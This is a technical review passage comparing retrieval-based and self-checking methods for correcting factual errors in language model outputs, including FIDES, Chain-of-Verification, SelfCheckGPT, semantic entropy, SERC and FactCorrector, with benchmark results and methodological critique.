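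The weakness of F1@K is that the score depends on the choice of *K*. The unrevised answer would score 0.89 with *K* at 16 and 0.46 with *K* at 50. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls such a constant "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes measuring recall more directly by retrieving documents about the question, extracting a list of facts from them, and checking how many the answer covers. That list depends on what the search finds.

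These choices can affect scores more than the methods under test do. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-evaluated five ways of training models to be more factual. Changing the source of evidence, the constant used for recall or the judging model moved the scores more than any of the training methods did. Removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for methods that gave long answers. If one study reports a score of 0.80 and another reports 0.70, the difference may therefore have nothing to do with the systems. A before-and-after comparison is informative only when everything else stays fixed.

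### FIDES: better evidence, few extra corrections

If poor retrieval held RARR back, a better search should help. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to provide one in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*. They argue that RARR's questions can miss claims or go off topic. For a draft about Mount Rainier, a question-based system generated a question about the mountain's height, which wasn't in the draft, but none about why the mountain is dangerous.

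Their pipeline, FIDES, uses the draft's own claims as search queries. A language model first splits the draft into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, so that "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" names Mount Rainier. The model then splits each sentence into single facts, and FIDES searches for each one. From there it largely follows RARR's steps for choosing snippets, checking and editing. In the Mount Rainier draft, it corrected the mountain's location from Oregon to Washington state. Finally, it pools the snippets for each sentence, because the facts in one sentence may need different sources. The sentence about danger, for example, also gives a reason, that many people live nearby, and it may take two sources to support both parts.

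Yan and colleagues also changed the measure. RARR's automatic attribution score uses the best snippet for each sentence, so adding more snippets can never lower it. Yan and colleagues therefore combined it with evidence precision, the share of the retrieved text that comes from snippets supporting at least one sentence. They call the harmonic mean of the two AF1. Unlike RARR's harmonic mean, AF1 leaves out preservation, so an editor could rewrite the whole draft without losing points for it.

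The researchers who tested FIDES compared it with their own rerun of RARR on up to six question sets, using 150 questions from each. FIDES's average AF1 was 0.19 higher than RARR's with GPT-3.5-turbo, and 0.13 to 0.14 higher with Gemini 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

FIDES had almost all of this advantage before it edited anything. Averaged over the five sets tested with GPT-3.5-turbo, editing raised the attribution score from 64.5 to 65.4 with FIDES and from 46.6 to 53.4 with RARR. FIDES mostly found support for the drafts as they stood. This fits the suspicion that many of the sentences RARR left without support were true, and that better search would have helped more than better editing.

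Pooling may explain part of the lead, because it gives the entailment model more text for each sentence, which can raise the score even if the search finds nothing new. In an ablation on factual questions, RARR scored 0.534 for AF1 and the full FIDES scored 0.714. A version of FIDES that searched with questions but still pooled its evidence scored 0.602, which suggests that more than half of the gain came from searching with facts.

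Searching with facts can also turn up pages that repeat a false claim, a risk Gao and colleagues noticed with sentence queries. Finding such a page would count as a success on both parts of AF1. Accuracy wasn't checked separately, so the results can't show how often this happened.

The editing step remained weak. Attribution sometimes fell after editing, and Yan and colleagues reported "abnormal" edit rates of 20% with Llama 3 70B as the editor and 43.75% with GPT-3.5-turbo. They suggest that the conflict check misses some fine-grained errors and that the editor introduces new ones. On a stricter yes-or-no test, the evidence supported FIDES's answers to 50% of factual questions, compared with 34.9% for RARR. On two sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the rates for FIDES were only 16.8% and 20%.

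## How can a model check itself without retrieval?

RARR and FIDES can correct a claim only if the search returns a page that shows whether it is true. Self-checking methods skip the search and rely on information already in the model. Some prompt the model to check its own draft, and others measure how closely its repeated answers to the same prompt agree.

### Questioning the draft

Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, resembles RARR with the search engine taken out. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, prompt one model to do four things in turn:

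1. Write a draft.
2. Read the draft and write questions that would check its claims.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Write a final answer, given the draft and the answers from step 3.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then asks itself where each of them was born and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list starts with Trump, followed by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

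The method relies on the model storing facts that it failed to use in the draft, and there is good evidence that this happens. On list questions like this one, Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, wrote drafts in which only about 17% of the names were right. When it answered a separate question about each name, about 70% of its answers were right.

Language models tend to repeat what is in their prompt, so if the draft is still there in the third step, when the model answers the checking questions, it may copy the error. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions on biographies. The "joint" version writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. The "factored" version answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. "Factor+revise" adds another call for each question, which compares the answer with the draft and flags any inconsistency.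 An automatic checker estimated the FActScores.

| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of supported and unsupported claims per biography. Supported claims fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported claims fell from 7.3 to 3.5. CoVe mostly deleted false claims and rarely replaced them with true ones. It was less selective on the list questions, where wrong names fell from 2.95 per answer to 0.68 in the best version, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

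The wording of the questions matters for the same reason that the separate prompts do. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the false claim, and the model tends to agree with it. On a harder set of lists, yes-or-no questions gave a precision of 0.19 and open questions gave 0.22. RARR's neutral search queries avoid a similar bias.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is a looser version of the same idea. A model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback, for up to four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 points. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue replies that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

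None of the seven tasks tested factual claims. Only school mathematics had clear right and wrong answers, and GPT-4's accuracy there rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of these problems wrong, yet its feedback approved 94% of its solutions. Gains rose above five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the model could often fix mistakes that it couldn't find on its own.

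### Sampling several answers

The simplest way to use repeated answers is to take a vote. A model solves a problem many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and the system returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method and tested it with 40 samples per question on four models, all of which improved at arithmetic. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, the model behind RARR, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

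Voting can work even when most attempts fail. If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over a dozen different numbers, the right answer still gets the most votes.

A program can count votes when the answers are single numbers, but no two biographies are identical. SelfCheckGPT extends the idea to longer text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, sample 20 further passages on the same subject and compare each sentence of the draft with all of them. In the version that worked best, a language model answers whether each sample supports the sentence, and

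score = samples that don't support the sentence / all samples

If the draft gives a birthplace that appears in 18 of the 20 samples, the sentence scores 0.1. If it appears in none of them, the sentence scores 1, and the model probably made up the birthplace.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested this on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators had labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in nearly three quarters of them. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 for ranking false sentences above true ones, compared with 73.0 for a random ranking. It had more trouble finding wholly invented sentences in biographies that were otherwise partly accurate, where it scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking.

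Manakul and colleagues also found that the same checker did better when they gave it the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the model's 20 samples. The score on the easier task barely changed, but the score on the harder one rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can agree in meaning and share hardly any words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before it measures how much they vary. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed and tested it further. The system samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris"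 go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. If *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ over all clusters *c* of *P*(*c*) × ln *P*(*c*)

The simplest version sets *P*(*c*) to the share of samples in cluster *c*, so it needs only the text of the answers. Suppose we ask a model ten times when India's 7th Central Pay Commission, the subject of RARR's example draft, submitted its report.

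| Meaning of the answer | Samples | *P*(*c*) | −*P*(*c*) × ln *P*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2016 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 2014 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | **1.03** |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. A value of 1.03 suggests that the model is partly guessing, so a system could withhold the answer or look it up.

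Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and entropy computed on the exact wording scored 0.69. The clustering can go wrong. In one example, the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave a full date and others only the year.

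For longer text, the method first splits the draft into claims, and a model writes questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answers each question three more times. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

### The case for self-checking

None of these methods needs a document index or adds search fees. An organisation that runs its own model can also check a draft without sending anything outside. RARR sends questions about the draft to a search engine, which could be a serious problem if the draft is about a patient or a lawsuit. Self-checking also avoids the risk that an outdated or mistaken web page will lead to a true statement being changed.

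Agreement measures detect guessing without labelled examples or access to the model's internals. They can also show which claims are worth a search. However, they need extra model calls. For a biography of eight sentences, the best version of SelfCheckGPT generates 20 more biographies and makes 160 comparisons. Four samples did almost as well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.78.

### Errors that stay the same

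Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Five independent samples will all agree on it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a majority vote will choose it 99% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 90–10 split. If the other 10% of answers agree with one another, the semantic entropy is 0.33. A model that is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer has the same entropy.

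In the pay-commission example, if all ten samples gave the date as 2016, the entropy would be zero and the system would treat the wrong date as certain. RARR could correct that date because a retrieved page gave a different one. Farquhar and colleagues built their method to find answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they write that it doesn't help with errors a model has learned consistently from its training data.

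*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that sampled answers can agree strongly and be wrong only when a single wrong answer has most of the probability. How often that happens depends heavily on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 16 models in several equivalent formats, such as with the options reordered. Changing the format changed the answers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, to 52% of questions on a medical test but only 23% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The model got only 29% of the medical questions and 20% of the TruthfulQA questions right. Most of its mistakes on the medical test changed with the format, so sampling could expose many of them, but most of its mistakes on TruthfulQA stayed the same.

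Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 further samples. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors.

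Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than chance. The drop was inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for agreement among the models' answers. A more informative result is that classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also did worse on these errors, so using the activations only partly solves the problem.

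A model's sampled answers to a medical question can all agree and still be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, mainly using the small open model Qwen3-8B. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those they were wrong. On a harder, expert-level test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

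Wang and colleagues then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again with that evidence in its prompt. Across their tests, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so a change is a warning sign that the votes alone could not provide. But most wrong answers stayed the same, and right answers were far more common. At those rates, the model would change 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 right ones on the 746 MedQA questions. A change is therefore a better reason to withhold the original answer than to replace it with the new one.

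Asking several different models helps if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But on a multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple choice makes matching wrong answers more likely because there are only a few wrong options.

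*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such a group is worth. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *γ*, their votes are about as informative as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *γ*)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten models used as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies.

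### Revising without outside feedback

After finding an error, a model still has to correct it, and in 2023 models were poor at this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the answer key. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

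| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

The GPT-4 results come from samples of 200 questions, so a change of two or three points could be chance. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be chance. The wrong options in that dataset often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed the model towards one of them. Milder wording reduced the losses. With one prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K in the first round, but no prompt they tried produced a gain.

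Huang and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for Self-Refine's success on a task in which the model must write text containing a long list of given words. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words before any revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

On GSM8K, voting improved GPT-3.5's accuracy more than debate did with the same number of responses. The model scored 76.7% with one answer, 88.2% with a vote over nine answers, and 83.0% when copies of it debated one another using nine responses.

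CoVe's gains are compatible with these results. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the model judged a whole answer while it could see that answer. In the better versions of CoVe, the model answers questions about one fact at a time without seeing the draft. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes consistent findings from later work by Tsui (2025). Models missed errors in their own text that they could correct when the same errors came from elsewhere, and adding the single word "Wait" restored some of this ability. Tsui traced the problem to training data that contains few examples of a writer correcting a mistake.

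Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to end each solution with a marker that either stops the model or starts another attempt. They used problems with known answers, first to teach the models which marker to choose and then to teach them to follow a wrong solution with a correct one. On 500 harder maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 33.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best rival training method. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two other systems, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

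Stronger models may also make fewer errors that they can correct themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, DeepSeek. It attributes this to strong models avoiding shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to see. Tan's results on stable errors fit this explanation.

### Reasoning models and missing facts

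Current reasoning models do much of this checking before they answer, in a long chain of thought where they often question a first idea and try another. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether longer thinking makes such models more factual. They had 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answer three sets of factual questions without search, and varied how long each model could think.

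For most models, extra thinking made little consistent difference to accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting but got about the same number of questions right. Raising GPT-5's effort from low to medium added 3 to 5 points on questions that combine several facts, but raising it to high added nothing more.

False answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, it guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Where longer reasoning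 reduced errors, as with Grok-3 mini, the reduction came mostly from the model declining to answer more often.

Zhao and colleagues explain the result with an argument from information theory. If the model's parameters contain no information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, further computation on those parameters can't create any. Thinking can still help a model recall a stored fact or combine several, which is why CoVe works at all. The models in this study are at least a generation old, and newer ones store more facts, but the argument applies to any model that answers without looking anything up.

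## How much more does retrieval gain than self-checking?

How much more retrieval gains than self-checking depends mostly on the subject of the draft. When experiments ran both kinds of method on the same drafts, most retrieval methods raised the factual precision of biographies by 0.13 to 0.33, while self-checking left it about the same on average or lowered it. On popular questions, self-checking gained almost as much as retrieval. On answers that were already mostly accurate, most methods of either kind gained nothing.

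### Biographies by small models

The most direct comparison is *SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, write biographies, then ran the drafts through five correction methods. One was CoVe, in which the model answers its own checking questions without searching. The other four used search: CoVe with search results added, RARR, Re-Ex, and the researchers' own pipeline, SERC. The researchers also tested all five on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges.

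| Method | 8B: precision | Supported / unsupported claims | TruthfulQA | 14B: precision | Supported / unsupported claims | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.598 | 14.3 / 9.6 | 50.0% | 0.485 | 10.3 / 10.9 | 67.5% |
| CoVe | 0.555 | 9.6 / 7.7 | 47.5% | 0.463 | 6.9 / 8.0 | 60.0% |
| CoVe with search | 0.727 | 12.9 / 4.8 | 75.0% | 0.743 | 13.0 / 4.5 | 82.5% |
| Re-Ex | 0.764 | 18.0 / 5.6 | 77.5% | 0.724 | 15.8 / 6.0 | 84.5% |
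| RARR | 0.800 | 18.4 / 4.6 | 68.5% | 0.765 | 16.2 / 5.0 | 70.5% |
| SERC | 0.857 | 15.9 / 2.7 | 80.0% | 0.815 | 18.4 / 4.2 | 85.0% |

Precision is the FActScore. The claim counts are rough averages per biography, obtained by multiplying the precision by the average number of claims.

CoVe made the biographies shorter and less accurate. With the 8B model, it removed about 4.7 supported claims per biography and only 1.9 unsupported ones. In CoVe's original tests, which used Llama 65B, most of the claims it removed were false. The drafts in the two studies were about equally accurate, so the difference probably comes from the checking. A small model's answers to its own questions may be no more accurate than its draft, although the two studies may also have prompted CoVe differently.

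Giving CoVe search results raised its precision by 0.17 with the 8B model and 0.28 with the 14B model. These gains are the best estimate of what the evidence contributes, because the rest of the method stayed much the same. Kim and colleagues also ran SERC on 20 biographies with its search switched off, so the model had only its own memory to check against. SERC's steps for splitting, checking and rewriting a draft did not improve precision, which fell from 0.683 to 0.670 with the 8B model and from 0.543 to 0.537 with the 14B model.

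Unlike RARR, SERC first compares the subject of the draft with the subject of the search results. If they are different people, it discards the draft and has the model write a new one from the evidence. Without this step, SERC turned a draft that confused the scientist Fernando da Costa Novaes with a footballer into a biography of an "ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

SERC then splits each sentence into claims and writes a single search query for all of them. The model summarises the results and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. It corrects contradicted claims, changes any others in the sentence that the corrections affect, and deletes those labelled not found. It then writes a new sentence from the resulting list of claims without seeing the old one. For example, one draft described Josh Mansour as a cricketer known for his fast bowling, and SERC changed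 his sport to rugby league and his skill to ball-carrying. RARR often corrects a fact but leaves the claims that depend on it unchanged. A version of SERC with a separate query for each claim did no better, and using one query per sentence cut token use by a third or more.

Deletion accounts for part of SERC's lead. With the 8B model, SERC's biographies had 78% as many claims as the drafts, while RARR's had 96%. On average, RARR's biographies had about two and a half more supported claims than SERC's and two more unsupported ones. If a complete biography were defined as 24 supported claims, about the length of a draft, RARR would score 0.78 on F1@K and SERC 0.75. With the 14B model, SERC ended with more supported claims than RARR and fewer unsupported ones.

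RARR raised the precision of the 8B model's biographies by 0.20, even though its gains had fallen by more than half in the original experiments when it used a smaller PaLM. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 can evidently do the editing that needed a very large model in 2022. RARR did worse on TruthfulQA, where it scored below CoVe with search by 6.5 points on the 8B model and 12 points on the 14B model. Wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions are often wrong from the first words and need replacing, but RARR is designed to make small edits. CoVe writes a new final answer, so it can drop the old one entirely.

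One weakness of the experiment is that Kim and colleagues both built the winning method and set up the methods it was compared with. They also tested only small models, which hold less factual knowledge than the models most people use. Finally, they tested altered versions of SERC on 20 biographies but compared them with SERC's score of 0.857 on the full test. The 20 drafts were easier, scoring 0.66 to 0.68 before correction, compared with 0.60 in the full test. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between SERC without search and its own drafts.

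### Questions the model can already answer

A biography of a minor scientist contains many facts that a small model never stored. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their pipeline, FactCorrector, on three kinds of drafts and found that the result changes when the subject is familiar.

FactCorrector splits a draft into claims and retrieves three Google results for each. A language model then estimates the probability that a passage supports or contradicts a claim or another passage. FactCorrector combines these estimates in a graphical model, which calculates how likely each claim and passage is to be true given its links to the others. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and each passage from a reliable source starts with 0.99.

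A simplified case shows how conflicting sources are weighed. Suppose both passages are certainly true to their sources and have no link to each other. One supports a claim with probability 0.8 and the other contradicts it with probability 0.9. The odds that the claim is true are then

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44

which is a probability of 0.31. FactCorrector labels any claim below 0.5 as false. A claim that stays at exactly 0.5, usually because no passage bears on it, counts as unverified. The rewriting model receives the false claims with all the passages linked to them, along with the unverified claims, which it should remove. The process repeats for as long as precision keeps rising. RARR has no comparable way to weigh conflicting snippets.

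Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared FactCorrector with several other methods, using four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B, Granite 4.0 Small and gpt-oss-120b. In self-revision, the model rewrites the answer from its own knowledge in a single pass. In question search, it rewrites the answer using search results for the user's question only. RAC searches for each claim separately, as FactCorrector does, but corrects each claim using only the documents found for that claim. The table gives the average precision over the four models.

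| Drafts | Before | Self-revision | Question search | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular questions | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Biographies | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| History questions | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The popular questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On these questions, self-revision raised precision by 0.17, compared with 0.16 for RAC and 0.21 for FactCorrector. FactCorrector's lead over self-revision was statistically significant with only one of the four models, gpt-oss-120b. With the other three, precision averaged 0.93 for self-revision and 0.94 for FactCorrector.

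Two features of this test favour self-revision. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the models may have seen much of this Reddit material in training. The errors were also easy to spot. Mixtral wrote about half the answers in the dataset to be false, and some are absurd. In one, Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous "by using his real name" and giving interviews. A model with basic knowledge of Bitcoin can correct this without a search.

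On biographies, self-revision barely changed average precision, while FactCorrector raised it by more than 0.2. Self-revision did poorly on average partly because of gpt-oss-120b, which expanded the biographies from 16 claims to 36 and cut their precision from 0.56 to 0.33. The revised biographies had a few more supported claims than the drafts, but about 17 more unsupported ones. Without that model, self-revision raised precision by 0.06 and FactCorrector by 0.22.

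Question search did almost as well as FactCorrector on biographies, and FactCorrector's lead over question search or RAC was not statistically significant with any of the models. This is unsurprising, because the user's question contains the person's name, and a search for the name finds pages that cover most of the claims. The results suggest that the large gain on biographies came from having evidence, and that the elaborate way of combining it added little.

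FactCorrector's narrow leads over the other methods may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scored all the methods with FactReasoner, the assessor on which FactCorrector is built. FactCorrector uses FactReasoner to select which claims to change and keeps a revision only if the FactReasoner score rises. If FactReasoner wrongly scores a true claim as false, FactCorrector can change the claim and get a higher score for the mistake. The other methods don't have this advantage. The bias can't explain why self-revision worked on popular questions and failed on biographies, because self-revision never used FactReasoner.

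Each model also judged its own revisions, and their scores differed widely. Llama scored the unrevised history answers at 0.89, and gpt-oss-120b scored the same answers at 0.69. The averages above are still usable because each model judged the drafts before and after revision.

Reasoning problems are another case where a model may already have what it needs. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested CoVe and RARR on seven sets of about 100 questions each, using several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the models and the seven sets, both methods gained 6.3 points.

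| Test | Without correction | CoVe | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8 | +2.3 | +4.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.0 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 18.6 | +18.9 | +18.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5 | +5.8 | +2.5 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2 | +9.9 | +5.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 75.1 | +4.2 | +7.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | +4.3 | +4.6 |

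RARR's lead on HotpotQA fits the expected pattern, since those questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. But the lead is only 2.4 points, which is small for tests of this size, and Self-Refine matched RARR there without search. The large gains on GPQA are hard to interpret because the models scored below 25% before correction, and guessing among the four options should give 25%. Some of the improvement may have come from getting the models to give a usable answer. Reasoning models gained little from either method.

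### News summaries and the quality of the evidence

Searching can fail to help even when the draft contains many errors. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, used RARR and CoVe to correct 819 summaries of news from 2023. The dataset's creators had introduced errors by changing names and relations, and human annotators had then labelled which summaries were still factual. GPT-4o mini ran both pipelines, answering the checking questions from its own knowledge, from search results, or from the original news article.

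A language model rated the factuality of the corrected summaries from 0 to 100. An entailment model estimated the probability that each one supported or contradicted a correct reference summary, and the table gives the averages as percentages.

| Source of evidence | RARR: factuality | Supports | Contradicts | CoVe: factuality | Supports | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 62 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 42 |
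| Bing snippets | 60 | 49 | 35 | 46 | 37 | 35 |
| Google snippets | 56 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 41 | 34 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 32 | 40 | 42 | 31 | 41 |
| Passages from full web articles | 50–51 | 24–28 | 30–32 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Original article | 67 | 47 | 19 | 63 | 43 | 18 |

The results of Vladika and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that both systems did better with search engines and that this shows a need for external search. RARR's judged factuality was 62 without search and lower with every search engine they tried. Its contradictions mostly fell, from 40 to between 30 and 35, but stayed at 40 with DuckDuckGo snippets. CoVe improved with Google but hardly at all with Bing. The results were also mixed with Llama 3.1 70B in place of GPT-4o mini. RARR's factuality rose from 59 to 62 with Google, stayed at 59 with Bing and fell to 48 with DuckDuckGo,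 while CoVe's fell with all three.

The original article was the only source that clearly improved both systems with GPT-4o mini. It roughly halved contradictions and raised judged factuality to 67 for RARR and 63 for CoVe. The editor and prompts were the same as in the other runs, so the difference comes from the evidence. A pipeline that searches the open web for last year's news has to find the right event, and the right version of it, among many related stories.

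Passages cut from full web articles gave the least support to the reference summary, even though full articles contain more information than search snippets. Vladika and colleagues selected the five passages most similar to each query and found that many were irrelevant, and the model worked the irrelevant material into the summary. Snippets were usually more relevant because search engines choose them to answer the query.

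GPT-4o mini also had an unusual advantage when working from memory, because some of the altered words made so little sense in context that a careful reader would suspect them without looking anything up. In one summary, a telescope image of a cluster of galaxies had let "biologists" peer into the distant universe. In another, the founder of a "triumphant" start-up was arrested for fraud over a scheme to sell the "thriving" company.

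Using Bing snippets, RARR repaired the start-up summary with a few small changes, so that it described the company as "ailing" and "struggling". CoVe wrote a longer text that first reported the arrest and later said there was no news of one. In a test with 25 people and ten summaries, RARR's versions scored 0.68 for quality and CoVe's scored 0.54. Both pipelines used search in that test, so the scores reflect how they edit, not whether search helps.

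Vladika and colleagues did not score the summaries before correction, so it is hard to tell how much RARR achieved from memory. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) scored 100 uncorrected summaries from the same dataset, also with an entailment model. These summaries scored 48 for supporting the reference and 42 for contradicting it. RARR's scores without search were close to these, at 45 and 40, so it may have changed very little that mattered.

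Xie and Ni also built a pipeline, MECV, and report that it beat RARR with Bing by 22 points on judged factuality, 82 to 60. This lead is weak evidence that MECV is better, because they took RARR's score from Vladika and colleagues, who used a different judge and sample. On Xie and Ni's own sample, the uncorrected summaries scored 81, so MECV gained one point.

MECV had excellent evidence but made so few edits that the evidence helped little. It gave two language models the opening of the original article, along with Wikipedia and web results, and edited a claim only if their average estimate of contradiction was above 0.5. It left the correct summaries alone, but on the 57 false ones it reduced contradictions only from 72 to 69. When Xie and Ni changed the model that extracts the claims and writes the corrections, MECV made no edits.

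In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) separated the steps at which evidence can fail to correct an answer. They collected wrong answers that four open models had given to difficult research questions, put each back into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and varied the evidence supplied with it. The table shows how often a model repeated the wrong answer, as a share of cases where it gave a definite answer.

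| Evidence supplied | Earlier answer stated with a hedge | Earlier answer stated confidently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 95.2% |
| Text on the topic | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| Partial evidence, without the answer | 29.5% | 53.2% |

The row without evidence approximates a model reviewing its own answer from memory, and there the models nearly always repeated the mistake. Better evidence made them less likely to repeat it. But even when the supplied text contained the correct answer, a confident earlier answer lowered accuracy, by 16.1 points for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. A retrieve-and-revise pipeline always gives its editor a draft, and most drafts sound confident, so some errors will remain even if the search is perfect.

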